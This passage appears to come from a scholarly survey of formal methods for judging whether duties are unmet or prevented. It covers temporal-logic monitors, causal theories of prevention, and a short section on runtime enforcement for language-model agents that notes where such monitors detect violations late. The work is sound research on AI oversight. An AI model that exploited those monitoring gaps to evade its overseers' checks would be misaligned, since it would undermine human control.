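| The auditor should have the file | The agent still has a copy | No copy is left |
|---|---|---|
| at some time | fulfilled | fulfilled |
| at the end | unmet | prevented |
| always, from delivery on | prevented | prevented |
| again, whenever it is lost | unmet | prevented |

To handle "at some time", the observer needs a record of whether the condition has already been met. Mantenoglou and colleagues give their planner such a record by adding a proposition that becomes true when a Sometime condition is first met and then stays true. The same method works here. If the goal is "the auditor has had the file", it stays true after Thursday, and the axioms for Desired need no further change.

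For goals that must hold "at the end", even the repaired axioms miss some cases of prevention. While the self-erasing file is open, it is on the disk, so the goal of having it there counts as fulfilled. But unless the behaviour ends at that moment, the file will be missing at the end, and the goal can no longer be met. An exact test would have to check for preventing propositions even when the goal is true.

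Mandatory and Undesired have no sample axioms, and copying those for Desired would give wrong results. Suppose the agent starts with only the backup. It can send the file only from the disk, so the file must be there at some point, which makes "on the disk" mandatory. After sending the file, the agent deletes the backup and its own copy. A copied axiom would then classify the mandatory principle as prevented even though it had already been met, so Mandatory needs the version with a memory.

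The natural rule for Undesired(P) is that the principle is fulfilled until P comes true and prevented from then on, with no unmet stage. If P prevents a goal that is still false when P comes true, the Desired principle for that goal becomes prevented in the same state, so this rule would often report the same damage twice. An observer that counted prevented principles to judge how badly things had gone would have to correct for this.

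### What a two-valued test loses

Much current work on machine ethics treats a principle as either met or unmet. For example, Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, model compliance with a norm as a yes-or-no verdict on an action in a state. They use degrees only for values, which an action can promote more or less.

Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, put such verdicts into a working program. They propose to build explicit, machine-checkable ethical properties into the development of AI systems. One sample property, at priority 30, is to respect explicit commitments. Each property has a violation predicate v(a), which is 1 if a candidate action a violates the property and 0 if it doesn't. The program adds up the violations at each priority level and ranks two actions by the highest level where their totals differ, with the lower total ranked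 first. If the totals are equal at every level, it reports that its ethical model does not determine a choice.

Suppose the agent has promised the auditor the file by Friday. On Wednesday it can send the file, wait, or delete the only copy, and no other property distinguishes these actions. What the program recommends depends on how somebody has written the predicate for commitments. Here are two candidates:

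| Wednesday's action | Status of the promise | "The auditor does not have the file" | "The auditor can no longer get the file" |
|---|---|---|---|
| send | fulfilled | 0 | 0 |
| wait | unmet | 1 | 0 |
| delete the only copy | prevented | 1 | 1 |

Since there are three statuses, any single yes-or-no test has to merge at least two. The predicate "does not have the file" makes waiting as bad as deleting, while "can no longer get the file" makes it as good as sending. A predicate that can become true only after the deadline would give 0 to all three actions on Wednesday, so the program would have no basis for choosing among them.

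Many purposes don't require a distinction between unmet and prevented principles. Most of Drechsler and Plump's sample properties are prohibitions, such as never endangering human life, and a prohibition normally has no stage at which it is unmet but could still be met. The distinction is also unnecessary once the behaviour is over. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* classifies an obligation as satisfied or violated over a complete run of a business process, after which an unmet obligation can no longer be met. The distinction matters only for promises, duties and goals that somebody judges while there is still time to act.

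Weighting violations does not restore the distinction between an unmet principle and a prevented one. In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026), an agent chooses the decision that minimises the weighted violations of its norms. A norm's weight reflects how serious it is to break that norm, and is the same whether or not the agent can still remedy the violation.

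A third or fourth value helps only if it concerns what is still possible, and in several schemes it concerns something else. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) has a language model score an agent's recent actions as 1 for a clear violation, 0 for none and 0.5 if it is uncertain. The 0.5 records the model's uncertainty, and on Wednesday nobody need be uncertain about an unsent file. *A Four-Valued Normative Intermediate Representation for ASP-Oriented Compliance Reasoning* (Yang, Wu and Ji, 2026) records evidence for a fact separately from evidence against it, so its extra values describe missing or conflicting evidence. In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, an organisation that illegally collects personal information and destroys it unread is "weakly compliant". It has already irreversibly broken the ban on collection, and the intermediate value records that it has made amends.

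Drechsler and Plump's program could express the missing distinction without changing its method of comparison. If the two predicates in the table are separate properties with the same priority, sending has no violations, waiting has one and deleting has two, which matches the order of the three statuses. But with several promises, one prevented promise would count the same as two unmet ones. Giving "can no longer get the file" a higher priority avoids this, but assumes that prevention is always worse, which is disputable.

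It is harder to find out whether the auditor can still get the file. Drechsler and Plump stress that their program takes such facts as given and cannot check them. Sileno and Zurek treat compliance as a satisfiability problem, in which the question is whether any course of action meets the requirements. Checking this again after each action, for the courses still available, distinguishes an unmet principle from a prevented one. It also catches a case missed by a plausible rule for promises that Drechsler and Plump suggest for future versions, which could keep a commitment active until the agent fulfils it or someone releases the agent from it. Under that rule, if the agent had destroyed the only copy and the auditor never released the agent, the commitment would stay active forever even though the agent could no longer fulfil it.

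## What temporal logic counts as impossible to meet

Computer scientists call checking a program while it is still running *runtime verification*. Like an observer of the auditor's file on Wednesday, the checker has seen only part of a run and has to judge it against a requirement about the whole. Runtime verification has an exact test for when a requirement can no longer be met, which is that no continuation of the run, however strange, would satisfy it.

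### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes one run at a time instead of a tree of possible futures. A run is an infinite sequence of states. If a program stops, *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) repeats its last state forever to make the run infinite. LTL has the ordinary "and", "or" and "not", plus operators that refer to later states. In these examples, each state is one day and the agent does at most one thing a day.

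| Formula | Operator | True on a given day if |
|---|---|---|
| X deliver | next | the agent delivers the file the following day |
| F deliver | eventually | the agent delivers it that day or on some later day |
| G ¬delete | always | the agent does not delete it that day or on any later day |
| ¬delete U deliver | until | the agent delivers it that day or later, and does not delete it on any day before that |

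A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true in the run's first state. "Next" and "until" are enough to define the other two operators, since F deliver means the same as true U deliver, and G ¬delete means the same as ¬F delete.

### Bad prefixes

Kupferman and Vardi, in *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (2001), call a finite history a *bad prefix* of a requirement if no continuation of it satisfies the requirement. If a device must output either zeros forever or ones forever, for example, the history 0001 is a bad prefix, and so is every longer finite history that begins with it. A requirement that becomes impossible to meet therefore stays impossible, and the shortest bad prefix of a run ends at the moment the requirement became impossible.

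A bare "eventually" formula such as F deliver, which says that the agent eventually delivers the file, has no bad prefixes. Any finite history without a delivery, however long, can be extended by a day on which the agent delivers the file, and the whole run then satisfies the formula. This holds even if the agent destroyed the only copy on the first day, because F deliver does not include the fact that a file with no remaining copies cannot be delivered.

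A deadline changes this. If today is Wednesday, "deliver by Friday" is

deliver ∨ X deliver ∨ XX deliver

where ∨ means "or". Three days without a delivery are a bad prefix, because nothing that happens on Saturday can alter them. In effect, the deadline turns a demand for something good into a ban on something bad, a Friday that ends with the file undelivered.

Alpern and Schneider distinguished two kinds of requirement on this basis. Every run that breaks a *safety* property reaches a point after which no continuation can repair it. A *liveness* property can still be met after any finite history. Logic alone therefore treats a duty to write to a friend some day as still open even after the friend has died.

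They also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. This is useful for the auditor's file once we add the missing fact, that the agent never delivers the file after deleting it:

F deliver ∧ G(delete → X G ¬deliver)

This formula does have bad prefixes. They are the histories in which the agent deletes the file before any delivery, and those in which it delivers the file after deleting it, which cannot really happen. The formula's liveness part is "deliver some day", and its safety part is "do not delete before delivering, and do not deliver after deleting". The unwritten ban on deleting first follows from the duty and the fact together. When a duty has no deadline, an agent that deletes the only copy before delivering it breaks the safety part and prevents the duty from being met, whereas delay leaves the safety part intact and the duty merely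 unmet.

The combined formula is still not a safety property, because an agent that neither delivers nor deletes violates it without producing a bad prefix. In *On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability*, Orna Kupferman and Gal Vardi (a different Vardi) call a requirement *counterable* if it has at least one bad prefix, even if some violations don't produce one.

### Three verdicts, then four

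A *monitor* is a program that reads a run as it unfolds and gives a verdict after each step. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) uses three verdicts. A formula is false if no continuation of the run satisfies it, true if every continuation does, and inconclusive otherwise. The paper's example is the rule that nothing bad may happen before a program has called its initialisation function. The verdict is false if something bad happens first, true if the call comes first, and inconclusive until one of them happens. Until then, a monitor with only two verdicts would have to give a misleading one.

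In the worst case, the size of the monitor that computes these verdicts is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. This seems to matter little in practice, since Bauer and colleagues found that almost all the monitors for a standard collection of requirements had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total.

But "inconclusive" is too broad a verdict. The formula G(request → F grant) means that a grant eventually follows every request. Its verdict is inconclusive after every finite history, because any pending request may still be granted and some future request may not be. Bauer and colleagues had already refined the verdict in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2007). An inconclusive formula is *possibly true* if the history so far would satisfy it if nothing more happened, and *possibly false* otherwise. Neither label expresses a probability. The request formula is possibly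 false whenever a request is pending.

De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, apply the four verdicts to business processes, whose runs come to an end. They work with Declare, a language that describes a process by the constraints it must satisfy and leaves the order of tasks otherwise free. Their names for the verdicts are closer to the vocabulary of duties:

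| Status of the principle | Bauer and colleagues | De Giacomo and colleagues | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| fulfilled for good | true | permanently satisfied | "deliver some day", after delivery |
| fulfilled so far | possibly true | temporarily satisfied | "never delete", before any deletion |
| unmet | possibly false | temporarily violated | "deliver some day", before delivery |
| prevented | false | permanently violated | "never delete", after a deletion |

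Every history gets exactly one of these four verdicts, which the original axioms of Botelho and colleagues don't guarantee. The verdicts also distinguish between a demand that is fulfilled for good and one that is fulfilled only for now. Once the file is delivered, the demand that the auditor have it at some time is fulfilled for good, but the demand that the auditor have it at the end is fulfilled only for now.

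On a finite run, "eventually" also means before the run ends. If a file is still undelivered when the process ends, "deliver some day" is permanently violated, because there are no continuations. Until then it is only "temporarily violated", even if the agent has already destroyed the file.

### An automaton with a trap

A monitor for "deliver by Friday, and never after deletion" needs only four states. Each step is now a single event instead of a day, and "over" is the event of Friday ending:

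(¬over U deliver) ∧ G(delete → X G ¬deliver)

The monitor starts in state 0 and moves to the state in the column for each event it reads.

| State | deliver | delete | Friday ends | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: waiting | 1 | 3 | 3 | temporarily violated |
| 1: delivered | 1 | 2 | 1 | temporarily satisfied |
| 2: delivered, then deleted | 3 | 2 | 2 | temporarily satisfied |
| 3: trap | 3 | 3 | 3 | permanently violated |

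Any other event leaves the state unchanged. No event leads out of state 3, so it is a *trap state*. De Giacomo and colleagues find such states by checking what each state can still reach. States 1 and 2 are accepting, meaning a run that stopped in either one would satisfy the formula. States 0 and 3 are not accepting, but the violation in state 0 is temporary because it can reach state 1. The violation in state 3 is permanent because it cannot reach any accepting state.

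An agent can also check the same table before it acts. Deletion leads directly from state 0 to the trap, so an agent that consulted the table on Tuesday, while the monitor was in state 0, would know not to delete the file. De Giacomo and colleagues' monitor can list the currently forbidden tasks at each step.

The monitor's verdicts can be wrong if the formula is wrong. If the agent deletes the file but has a backup, the monitor still goes to the trap, because the formula excludes delivery after any deletion. Replacing "delete" with "lose the last copy" would fix this. The monitor also has a move from state 2 to the trap, which stands for a second delivery after the file is gone. That delivery cannot happen, so states 1 and 2 should count as permanently satisfied. They don't, because the formula expresses the impossibility as a rule that somebody might break. Removing the move from the table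 corrects the verdicts.

### Failure before anyone breaks a rule

The automaton checks the two halves of its formula together. Checking them separately gives a later answer:

| Event | "Deliver by Friday" | "Never deliver after deletion" | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | temporarily violated | temporarily satisfied | temporarily violated |
| Wednesday: the agent deletes the file | temporarily violated | temporarily satisfied | permanently violated |
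| Friday ends | permanently violated | temporarily satisfied | permanently violated |

On Wednesday the agent can still meet the deadline by delivering the file, or meet the other constraint by never delivering it. It cannot do both, so failure is certain two days before either constraint is broken.

De Giacomo and colleagues show this with a booking process. A customer who pays must eventually get a ticket, and no customer may both get a ticket and cancel. Suppose a customer pays, accepts the regulations and then cancels. The cancellation doesn't change the verdict on any single constraint, but the verdict on all of them together changes to "permanently violated". A monitor that checked each constraint separately wouldn't report a permanent violation until the process ended without a ticket.

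They call this situation a *conflict*, when two constraints are permanently violated in combination but neither is on its own. At least one constraint must then fail, but which one may still be open. The company can withhold the ticket and break its duty to the paying customer, or issue it and break the ban on tickets after cancellation. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore let the designer specify which constraint to prefer. There is no such choice with the deleted file, because one of the two "constraints" is a fact that nobody can break, so the duty must fail.

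Early verdicts can be hard to understand. Kupferman and Vardi give the formula G(p ∨ (Xq ∧ X¬q)), which requires that in every state either p is true or q is both true and false in the next state. Since q cannot be both, a single state where p is false is already a bad prefix. But the record shows only that p is false, which the formula appears to allow. Kupferman and Vardi call a prefix *informative* if it shows fully why the formula is violated, and this one does not. Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor should report the violation at the earliest bad prefix anyway. Early reporting seems right for an agent that may still be able to warn the auditor, although somebody then has to work out why the requirement failed.

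### What logic allows and what the actor can do

A monitor based on logic alone allows for every continuation that does not contradict itself. Botelho and colleagues allow only for what the actor can bring about with its own actions. If a demand is permanently violated in logic, no continuation satisfies it, so no plan can either, and the same demand counts as prevented for every actor. But prevention does not imply permanent violation. After the deletion of the only copy, no plan of the agent's leads to a delivery, yet F deliver is only "temporarily violated" in logic.

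The weaker test has a practical advantage. As Bauer and colleagues point out, runtime verification works even when nobody has described the system's inner workings. The planning check needs a description of every action the actor can perform.

One can also combine the two. Adding "never deliver after deletion" to the formula removes some continuations that are logically possible but cannot happen. Adding a complete description of the actor's actions would remove the rest, and the monitor would then give the same result as the planning check. But if an addition is false, the monitor can report too early that the principle is impossible to meet. For example, "nobody can deliver the file after the deletion" is false if a colleague has a copy.

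### The wrong order

LTL can express both readings of the robot's ordering principle, "B on C before A on B". Write *a* for "A is on B" and *b* for "B is on C". Strict precedence requires that A not be on B until B is on C, or that A never be on B at all:

(¬a U b) ∨ G ¬a

MustPrecede, the ordering principle of Botelho and colleagues, is more forgiving. One way to write it as a demand on a whole run is

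G ¬a ∨ (a ∧ b) ∨ F(b ∧ ¬a ∧ F a)

This is true if A is never on B, if both propositions are true at the start, or if at some point B is on C without A on B and A is on B later. Here are both formulas applied to the robot's run, which starts with A on C:

| State | Last move | Strict precedence | MustPrecede as a formula | Botelho and colleagues' status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied | indifferent |
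| 1 | A onto B | permanently violated | temporarily violated | unmet |
| 2 | A onto the table | permanently violated | temporarily violated | indifferent |
| 3 | B onto C | permanently violated | temporarily violated | indifferent |
| 4 | A onto B | permanently violated | permanently satisfied | fulfilled |

Strict precedence fails for good in state 1, while MustPrecede stays open until the robot redoes the steps in the right order. (In states 2 and 3, the formula still registers the earlier mistake, whereas Botelho and colleagues' status depends on whether A is on B now.)

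Strict precedence is a safety property, while the formula for MustPrecede is a liveness property. Any finite history can continue with B on C and A elsewhere, followed by A on B. Showing that MustPrecede is prevented therefore requires a fact about the world in addition to logic, for example that someone has glued A to B.

Declare's precedence constraint is strict. If a clerk hands out a ticket before the customer pays, payment the next day does not repair the violation. Whether an ordering rule should be this strict depends on why the order matters. Suppose someone must approve a file before the agent sends it to an auditor. If the rule is meant to keep the auditor from ever seeing unchecked figures, one early delivery defeats it. If the auditor only needs to end up with an approved copy, the agent can still get approval and send the file again.

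### Temporal rules for language-model agents

These methods now apply to agents built on large language models. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes temporal logic as the dominant specification language for verifying these agents.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents AGENT-C, which prevents an agent from breaking a developer's temporal rules by translating them into logic and constraining what the model can generate. Across several benchmarks, the agents followed the rules in 100% of cases, caused no harm, and did their tasks at least as well as agents with existing safeguards. This is strong evidence that such rules can be enforced, at least when they concern the agent's own actions. But while blocking actions can keep an agent from deleting the file it must deliver by Friday, the agent can still miss the deadline by not acting in time.

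*VIGIL* (2026) checks whole runs of agent "skills", packages of instructions and tools, against rules drawn from their documentation. Typical rules are that a certain check must come before an action, or that forbidden flows of data never occur. These are safety properties, and the rule about checks is a strict precedence, so doing the check afterwards does not help. On 152 labelled runs and 216 real-world executions, *VIGIL* caught 95.8% of violations (recall), and 89.6% of its alarms were correct (precision). It found 34 confirmed violations, including a defect in an NVIDIA specification that the maintainer acknowledged.

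A third system, TemporalGuard, treats a conversation with a language model as a run and checks it against rules about the past. *SoK* (2026), a review of formal methods for checking information, notes that such rules can express "an alarm goes off within k steps" but not a limit on the rate of false alarms. The alarm rule has the same weakness as a deadline for the auditor's file. If somebody disconnects the alarm in the first step, a check that only looks back for a missing alarm doesn't find the violation until k steps later, unless the rule also mentions the disconnection.

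A test that counts a duty as impossible to meet only when no continuation satisfies it is less useful for language models, because they choose their outputs partly at random. If an agent would recover from a mistake one time in a million, its duty still counts as possible to meet under that test, although anyone relying on the agent should treat it as impossible. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* accordingly treats the safety of such agents as probabilistic.

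## Which action did the preventing

A monitor can detect on Wednesday that the duty to deliver the auditor's file has become impossible to meet, but its verdict doesn't show whether the agent deleted the only copy or the disk failed. To distinguish these cases, we need an account of what it means for an action, or a failure to act, to prevent something.

### Preventing as a kind of act

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright offered such an account in *Norm and Action* (1963). He described elementary acts by the changes they bring about or stop. For any state of affairs, such as the file being on the disk, there are four:

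| Act | Example |
|---|---|
| bring the state about | copy the file onto the disk |
| destroy it | delete the file |
| preserve it when it would otherwise vanish | stop a clean-up program from erasing the file |
| suppress it when it would otherwise arise | stop another program from copying the file onto the disk |

Preserving and suppressing are both ways of preventing a change. The state is the same before and after, so a record of states alone would not distinguish them from doing nothing. They are acts because the change would have happened if the agent had not interfered, so an agent that guards a file against no threat has not prevented anything.

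Each act also has a matching forbearance. For von Wright, an agent forbears from an act only if it can perform the act and does not. An agent with no access to the disk therefore does not forbear from protecting the file.

Preventing a change is different from making a principle impossible to meet. If the agent was never going to send the file, no delivery was on its way on Wednesday, so deleting the only copy did not suppress a delivery in von Wright's sense. The deletion still made the duty impossible to meet, because it removed the last chance to send the file, even though the agent was not going to take that chance.

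### Causes, enables, prevents, excludes

*Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) describes a program that works out the causal relations between the events of a scenario. An earlier system, presented in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017), traced only consequences that actually occurred, so it could not represent a delivery that somebody averted.

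The newer program separates *automatic events*, which happen as soon as their preconditions are true, from choices, which also depend on an agent. A choice can be an action or an omission. The relation between two events depends on whether the earlier one supplies or removes a precondition, and on whether the later one is automatic:

| | The later event is automatic | The later event is a choice |
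|---|---|---|
| The earlier event supplies a precondition | causes | enables |
| The earlier event removes a precondition | prevents | excludes |

The columns reflect Berreby and colleagues' view that we may be fully responsible for the automatic events we cause, but not fully causally responsible for what other people choose. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, Pat causes the harm, while John only enables Pat's action.

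An event E *prevents* an automatic event U under three conditions:

- E removes a precondition of U, or of another automatic event that would have caused U.
- All the other preconditions of U are true.
- U does not occur.

Similarly, an event *excludes* a choice if it removes a precondition of the choice (or of an automatic event that would have enabled the choice), the other preconditions are true, and the choice never becomes available. Requiring the other preconditions to be true limits both relations to things that were about to happen. For example, stopping a car does not prevent a collision if there was nobody on the road to hit.

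Suppose that at five on Friday a program will send the auditor whatever file is in a certain folder. If the agent deletes the only copy on Wednesday and everything else is ready on Friday, the deletion prevents the transfer. Suppose instead that the agent itself must send the file, through a portal that opens on Thursday. The deletion then excludes sending the file. It also excludes *omitting* to send it, because nobody can omit an action that is not available. On Friday the agent has no file to send, so it is not failing to send it in this sense.

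The deletion excludes the choice only if the portal opens afterwards. Under the rules printed in the paper, a choice is excluded only if it never arises in the scenario. If the portal had been open on Tuesday and the agent had not used it, the choice would already have arisen, and Wednesday's deletion would exclude nothing. Prevention has the same problem with repeated events. If the transfer also ran last Friday, the deletion does not count as preventing it this Friday, unless the modeller gives each transfer its own name. Checking only the times after the deletion would fix both problems.

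If one event causes another, it also prevents whatever the second event prevents. For example, if the agent sets a timer that automatically wipes the disk, and the wipe prevents the transfer, then setting the timer prevents the transfer too. This rule does not extend to enabling. Suppose an administrator gives the agent permission to delete files, and the deletion prevents the transfer. The administrator enables the deletion, but Berreby and colleagues leave open whether the administrator thereby prevents the transfer or merely "enables to prevent" it.

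Legal philosophers disagree about a similar question, whether someone who merely enables another person's wrong causes the resulting evil. Michael Moore, like H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, denies it, whereas John Gardner counts complicity as a cause. Berreby and colleagues can represent Gardner's view by adding one rule, so whoever sets up the program has to decide which view it follows.

### "Did not happen" and "can no longer happen"

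This use of "prevents" is weaker than Botelho and colleagues' relation Prevents/2 in that it requires only that the event did not occur, not that it could no longer occur. Suppose the agent deletes the file while a backup exists, and nobody restores it. The folder is empty at five on Friday, so the deletion prevented the transfer in this sense, even though anyone with access to the backup could have restored the file on Thursday.

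The relation is also more demanding in another way, because everything else the transfer needs must be in place. The two can therefore come apart in both directions:

| Wednesday's deletion | Did it prevent the transfer, for Berreby and colleagues? | Was delivery impossible from Wednesday on? |
|---|---|---|
| only copy, everything else ready on Friday | yes | yes |
| backup exists, nobody restores it | yes | no |
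| backup exists, somebody restores it in time | no | no |
| only copy, but the network is also down on Friday | no | yes |

If a backup exists, the answer in the middle column depends on what people do after Wednesday. This is reasonable when explaining a finished scenario, but it makes the relation a poor guide while there is still time to act.

### Preventing by doing nothing

In this model, an omission occurs when an agent could perform an action, no higher-priority event displaces that action, and the agent does not perform it. Each omission is tied to one action, so an idle agent with five available actions makes five omissions. An omission does not change the state of the world, but the model gives it causal effects opposite to those of the action. For example, omitting to turn off a light causes the light to still be on.

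An omission can prevent something. Suppose Friday's transfer runs only if the file is in the folder and the agent confirms the transfer on Thursday. The file is in the folder, but the agent doesn't confirm the transfer, although it could, and the transfer never runs. Confirming would have supplied the missing precondition, so the omission counts as removing it and prevents the transfer. If the confirmation page had been down all Thursday, the agent could not have confirmed the transfer, so its inactivity would not have been an omission and would not have prevented the transfer.

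The same reasoning applies to everyone else who could have confirmed the transfer. If six colleagues had access to the page, each of them prevented the transfer by not confirming it, even one who had never heard of the auditor. That is acceptable for a causal relation, but it means that preventing something in this sense is far from enough to make someone blameworthy.

The program treats an action as impossible immediately after the agent omits it, even if its preconditions still hold. This modelling shortcut stops the same omission from recurring at every step, and it does no harm when the agent faces a single yes-or-no decision. It causes trouble for duties that stay open for many steps, because the program briefly treats an agent as unable to do something it has only postponed. If each step is a day, an agent that puts off confirming on Monday cannot confirm on Tuesday.

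### "Have I made this outcome unavoidable?"

Berreby and colleagues describe these causal relations as "blind", because they ignore the context. They therefore add four tests for a choice that already has one of the relations to an outcome:

- **Simple counterfactual validity.** Would the outcome have been different if the agent had chosen otherwise? The program reverses this choice, repeats every other action that is still possible and adds no new ones.
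- **Cruciality.** Could anything else have led to the outcome? The program examines every scenario with the same past but without the choice. The choice is crucial if the outcome occurs in none of them.
- **Extrinsic necessity.** Was the outcome unavoidable even without the choice? It was if it occurs in every one of those scenarios.
- **Elicited necessity.** Did the choice make the outcome unavoidable? The program now examines the scenarios that include the choice, and the answer is yes if the outcome occurs in all of them.

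One example shows how counterfactual validity differs from cruciality. Paul gives first aid to an injured driver, takes the driver to safety and calls for help, and the driver recovers fully. Without the call, the driver would have recovered only partially, but Paul could then have made a full recovery possible by helping with muscle rehabilitation. The call is counterfactually valid because the program does not add rehabilitation that Paul never performed. It is not crucial because one possible scenario has no call and still ends in full recovery.

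Elicited necessity comes closest to the idea of making a principle impossible to meet. In another example, a cook lights an oven and leaves, knowing that nobody else can come in to turn it off, and a fire starts. A second cook lights an oven expecting the next baker to use it and turn it off, but the baker does not arrive, and that kitchen burns too. Only the first cook made the fire unavoidable by lighting the oven, because the baker could still have stopped the second fire.

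An outcome that was unavoidable all along also remains unavoidable after any choice. So elicited necessity has to be combined with extrinsic necessity to find the action that made the difference. Here are the four combinations for the auditor's file:

| What the agent does on Wednesday | Was failure unavoidable without this action? | Was it unavoidable after this action? |
|---|---|---|
| deletes the file; a backup exists, but nobody restores it | no | no |
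| deletes the only copy, which an unstoppable clean-up was about to erase | yes | yes |
| deletes the only copy, which was safe | no | yes |
| moves the only copy from a dying disk to a spare one; nobody connects the spare | yes | no |

Deleting the safe copy is a preventing action because the agent could meet its duty before the deletion and cannot afterwards. Berreby and colleagues hold that this combination strengthens the agent's responsibility, and they use it to express an existing definition of active causal responsibility. If the clean-up was going to erase the file anyway, they regard responsibility as diminished. If both answers are no, they call the combination neutral. The move to the spare disk is debatable because it took the file out of the folder but was also the only chance of saving it.

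Unlike the planning check of Botelho and colleagues, these tests cover the choices of every agent in the scenario, so a deletion does not make failure unavoidable if a technician can undo it. An observer deciding whether to call the technician needs this wider test.

### Why a missing delivery is hard to trace

*Action Languages Based Actual Causality in Ethical Decision Making Contexts* (Sarmiento, Cavalli and colleagues, 2022) takes its definition of causation from law. Lawyers commonly use the *but-for test*, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have occurred without it. The test fails when there is more than one sufficient cause. In the paper's example, two factories each discharge enough waste to leave a village without drinking water. Under the but-for test, neither caused the shortage, because the other would have caused it anyway.

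The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the *NESS test* instead, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. If both factories discharge waste at the same time, both are causes. If one discharges waste hours earlier and the water supply fails before the other starts, only the earlier factory is a cause.

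Sarmiento and colleagues' version of this test can find the causes of negative facts as well as positive ones. If the agent deletes the file, the deletion is the cause of the file not being on the disk. But the auditor lacked the file from the start and never received it. Under their definition, the cause of such a fact is the last event that made it true, which here is the starting state. The deletion therefore does not count as a cause of the auditor not having the file, even though it prevented the delivery.

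This explains why they left "prevent" for future work and called causing an event not to occur "a far more complex relation" than making a fact false. In the solution they sketched, an event fails to occur because a condition that had to be false became true, and whatever caused that condition also caused the event not to occur. "The file is missing" is such a condition for Friday's transfer, so the deletion would count as preventing the transfer. They did not settle what to do if several such conditions become true, for instance if the file is missing and the network is down. *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System* (Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2025) still lists omission and negative causation as future work.

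### When something else would have stopped it anyway

In *Redundant Causation* (1995), the philosopher Michael McDermott imagines catching a cricket ball that was heading for a brick wall with a window behind it. Most people first say that the catch didn't prevent the ball from hitting the window, because the wall would have stopped it. McDermott then points out that the catcher and the wall between them kept the window safe, and that the wall did nothing, since the ball never reached it. Many people then change their minds and credit the catch.

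In *Preemptive Prevention* (2000), John Collins replaces the wall with a second fielder who would have caught the ball if the first had missed. It now seems much more natural to say that the first fielder prevented the damage. Collins thinks this is because a second fielder might easily drop the ball, while it is far-fetched to imagine the wall failing to stop it.

Suppose the agent deletes the only copy of the auditor's file at nine on Wednesday, but a backup cause would have deleted it at ten anyway. In one version, the backup cause is a clean-up program that nobody could have stopped, and nobody could have sent or copied the file before it ran. In the other, it is a colleague. Did the agent's deletion make the difference in either version?

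| Test | Clean-up at ten | Colleague at ten |
|---|---|---|
| but-for test: would the delivery have happened without the deletion? | no | no |
| NESS: did the deletion cause the file to be gone? | yes | yes |
| Berreby and colleagues: did it prevent the transfer? | yes | yes |
| Berreby and colleagues: is that relation counterfactually valid? | no | yes |
| Did it take the duty from "can still be met" to "prevented"? | no | yes |

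The counterfactual test of Berreby and colleagues gives the same pattern as Collins's fielders, but for a different reason. If the program removes the agent's deletion, the clean-up still runs because it is automatic. The program does not add a deletion by the colleague, because the colleague never deleted the file in the original scenario. Berreby and colleagues say they have not yet studied pre-emption, so the match seems to be a by-product of their rule against adding new actions.

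The two explanations give different answers if the colleague has carried out every instruction for twenty years and the clean-up program crashes half the time. The colleague is more like the wall if the difference depends on how easily the backup could fail, but still like the fielder if it depends on whether the backup is a choice. For responsibility, the distinction based on choice is clearly better, because without it two people who were both ready to delete the file could each use the other as an excuse. Berreby and colleagues mention a mob member who defends a murder by saying that someone else in the mob would have done it, but condemning the murderer still seems right.

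*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) combines the two approaches. It shows that a definition Beckers developed earlier with Joost Vennekens amounts to the NESS test plus a requirement that the cause make a difference. Beckers weakened that requirement because it gave poor results in cases of pre-emption.

Comparing an action with what would otherwise have happened also requires choosing the alternative. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) measure harm against a default action, such as giving a patient a placebo. They compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% alive, but only the second kills people who would have recovered untreated, and they make up 10% of all patients. Deleting the auditor's file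 looks harmful if the default is to keep it, and harmless if the default is an office policy that erases it an hour later. Richens and colleagues found that this way of measuring harm raises the same puzzles as causation.

### Taking away the protection

An agent can also prevent a delivery without erasing the file itself. Suppose a clean-up program erases every unlocked file at midnight on Wednesday. The auditor's file is locked, but the agent unlocks it at five in the afternoon, and at midnight the program erases the only copy. The lock would have prevented the erasure, and the agent prevented the lock from doing so. Philosophers call this structure *double prevention*.

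In *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), Ned Hall describes a pilot, Billy, who shoots down an enemy fighter that would have shot down Suzy's bomber. Suzy then bombs her target. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but no process connects the shot to the explosion. Hall concludes that "cause" covers two relations, *dependence* and *production*, and that cases like this one, called double prevention, involve only dependence. On this view, the loss of the file depends on the agent unlocking it, while the clean-up program produces the loss.

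In *Actual Causation*, Andreas and Günther (2022) propose an analysis meant to cover both double prevention and pre-emption. On their analysis, one event causes another only if some causal model contains no information about whether the second event occurs, but implies that it will occur if the first does. Unlocking the file meets this condition, because a model that includes the midnight clean-up but leaves open whether the file is erased implies that it will be erased if it is unlocked.

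Under the definitions of Berreby and colleagues, the verdict depends on how one describes the lock. If being unlocked is a precondition of the erasure, the agent supplies that precondition and so causes the erasure, which prevents the transfer. If the lock is instead a guard program that automatically steps in before the clean-up, disabling it prevents the intervention, but no rule connects the missing intervention to the erasure. The agent then has no causal relation to the loss, and the four further tests do not apply to its action, because they cover only pairs of events that are already related.

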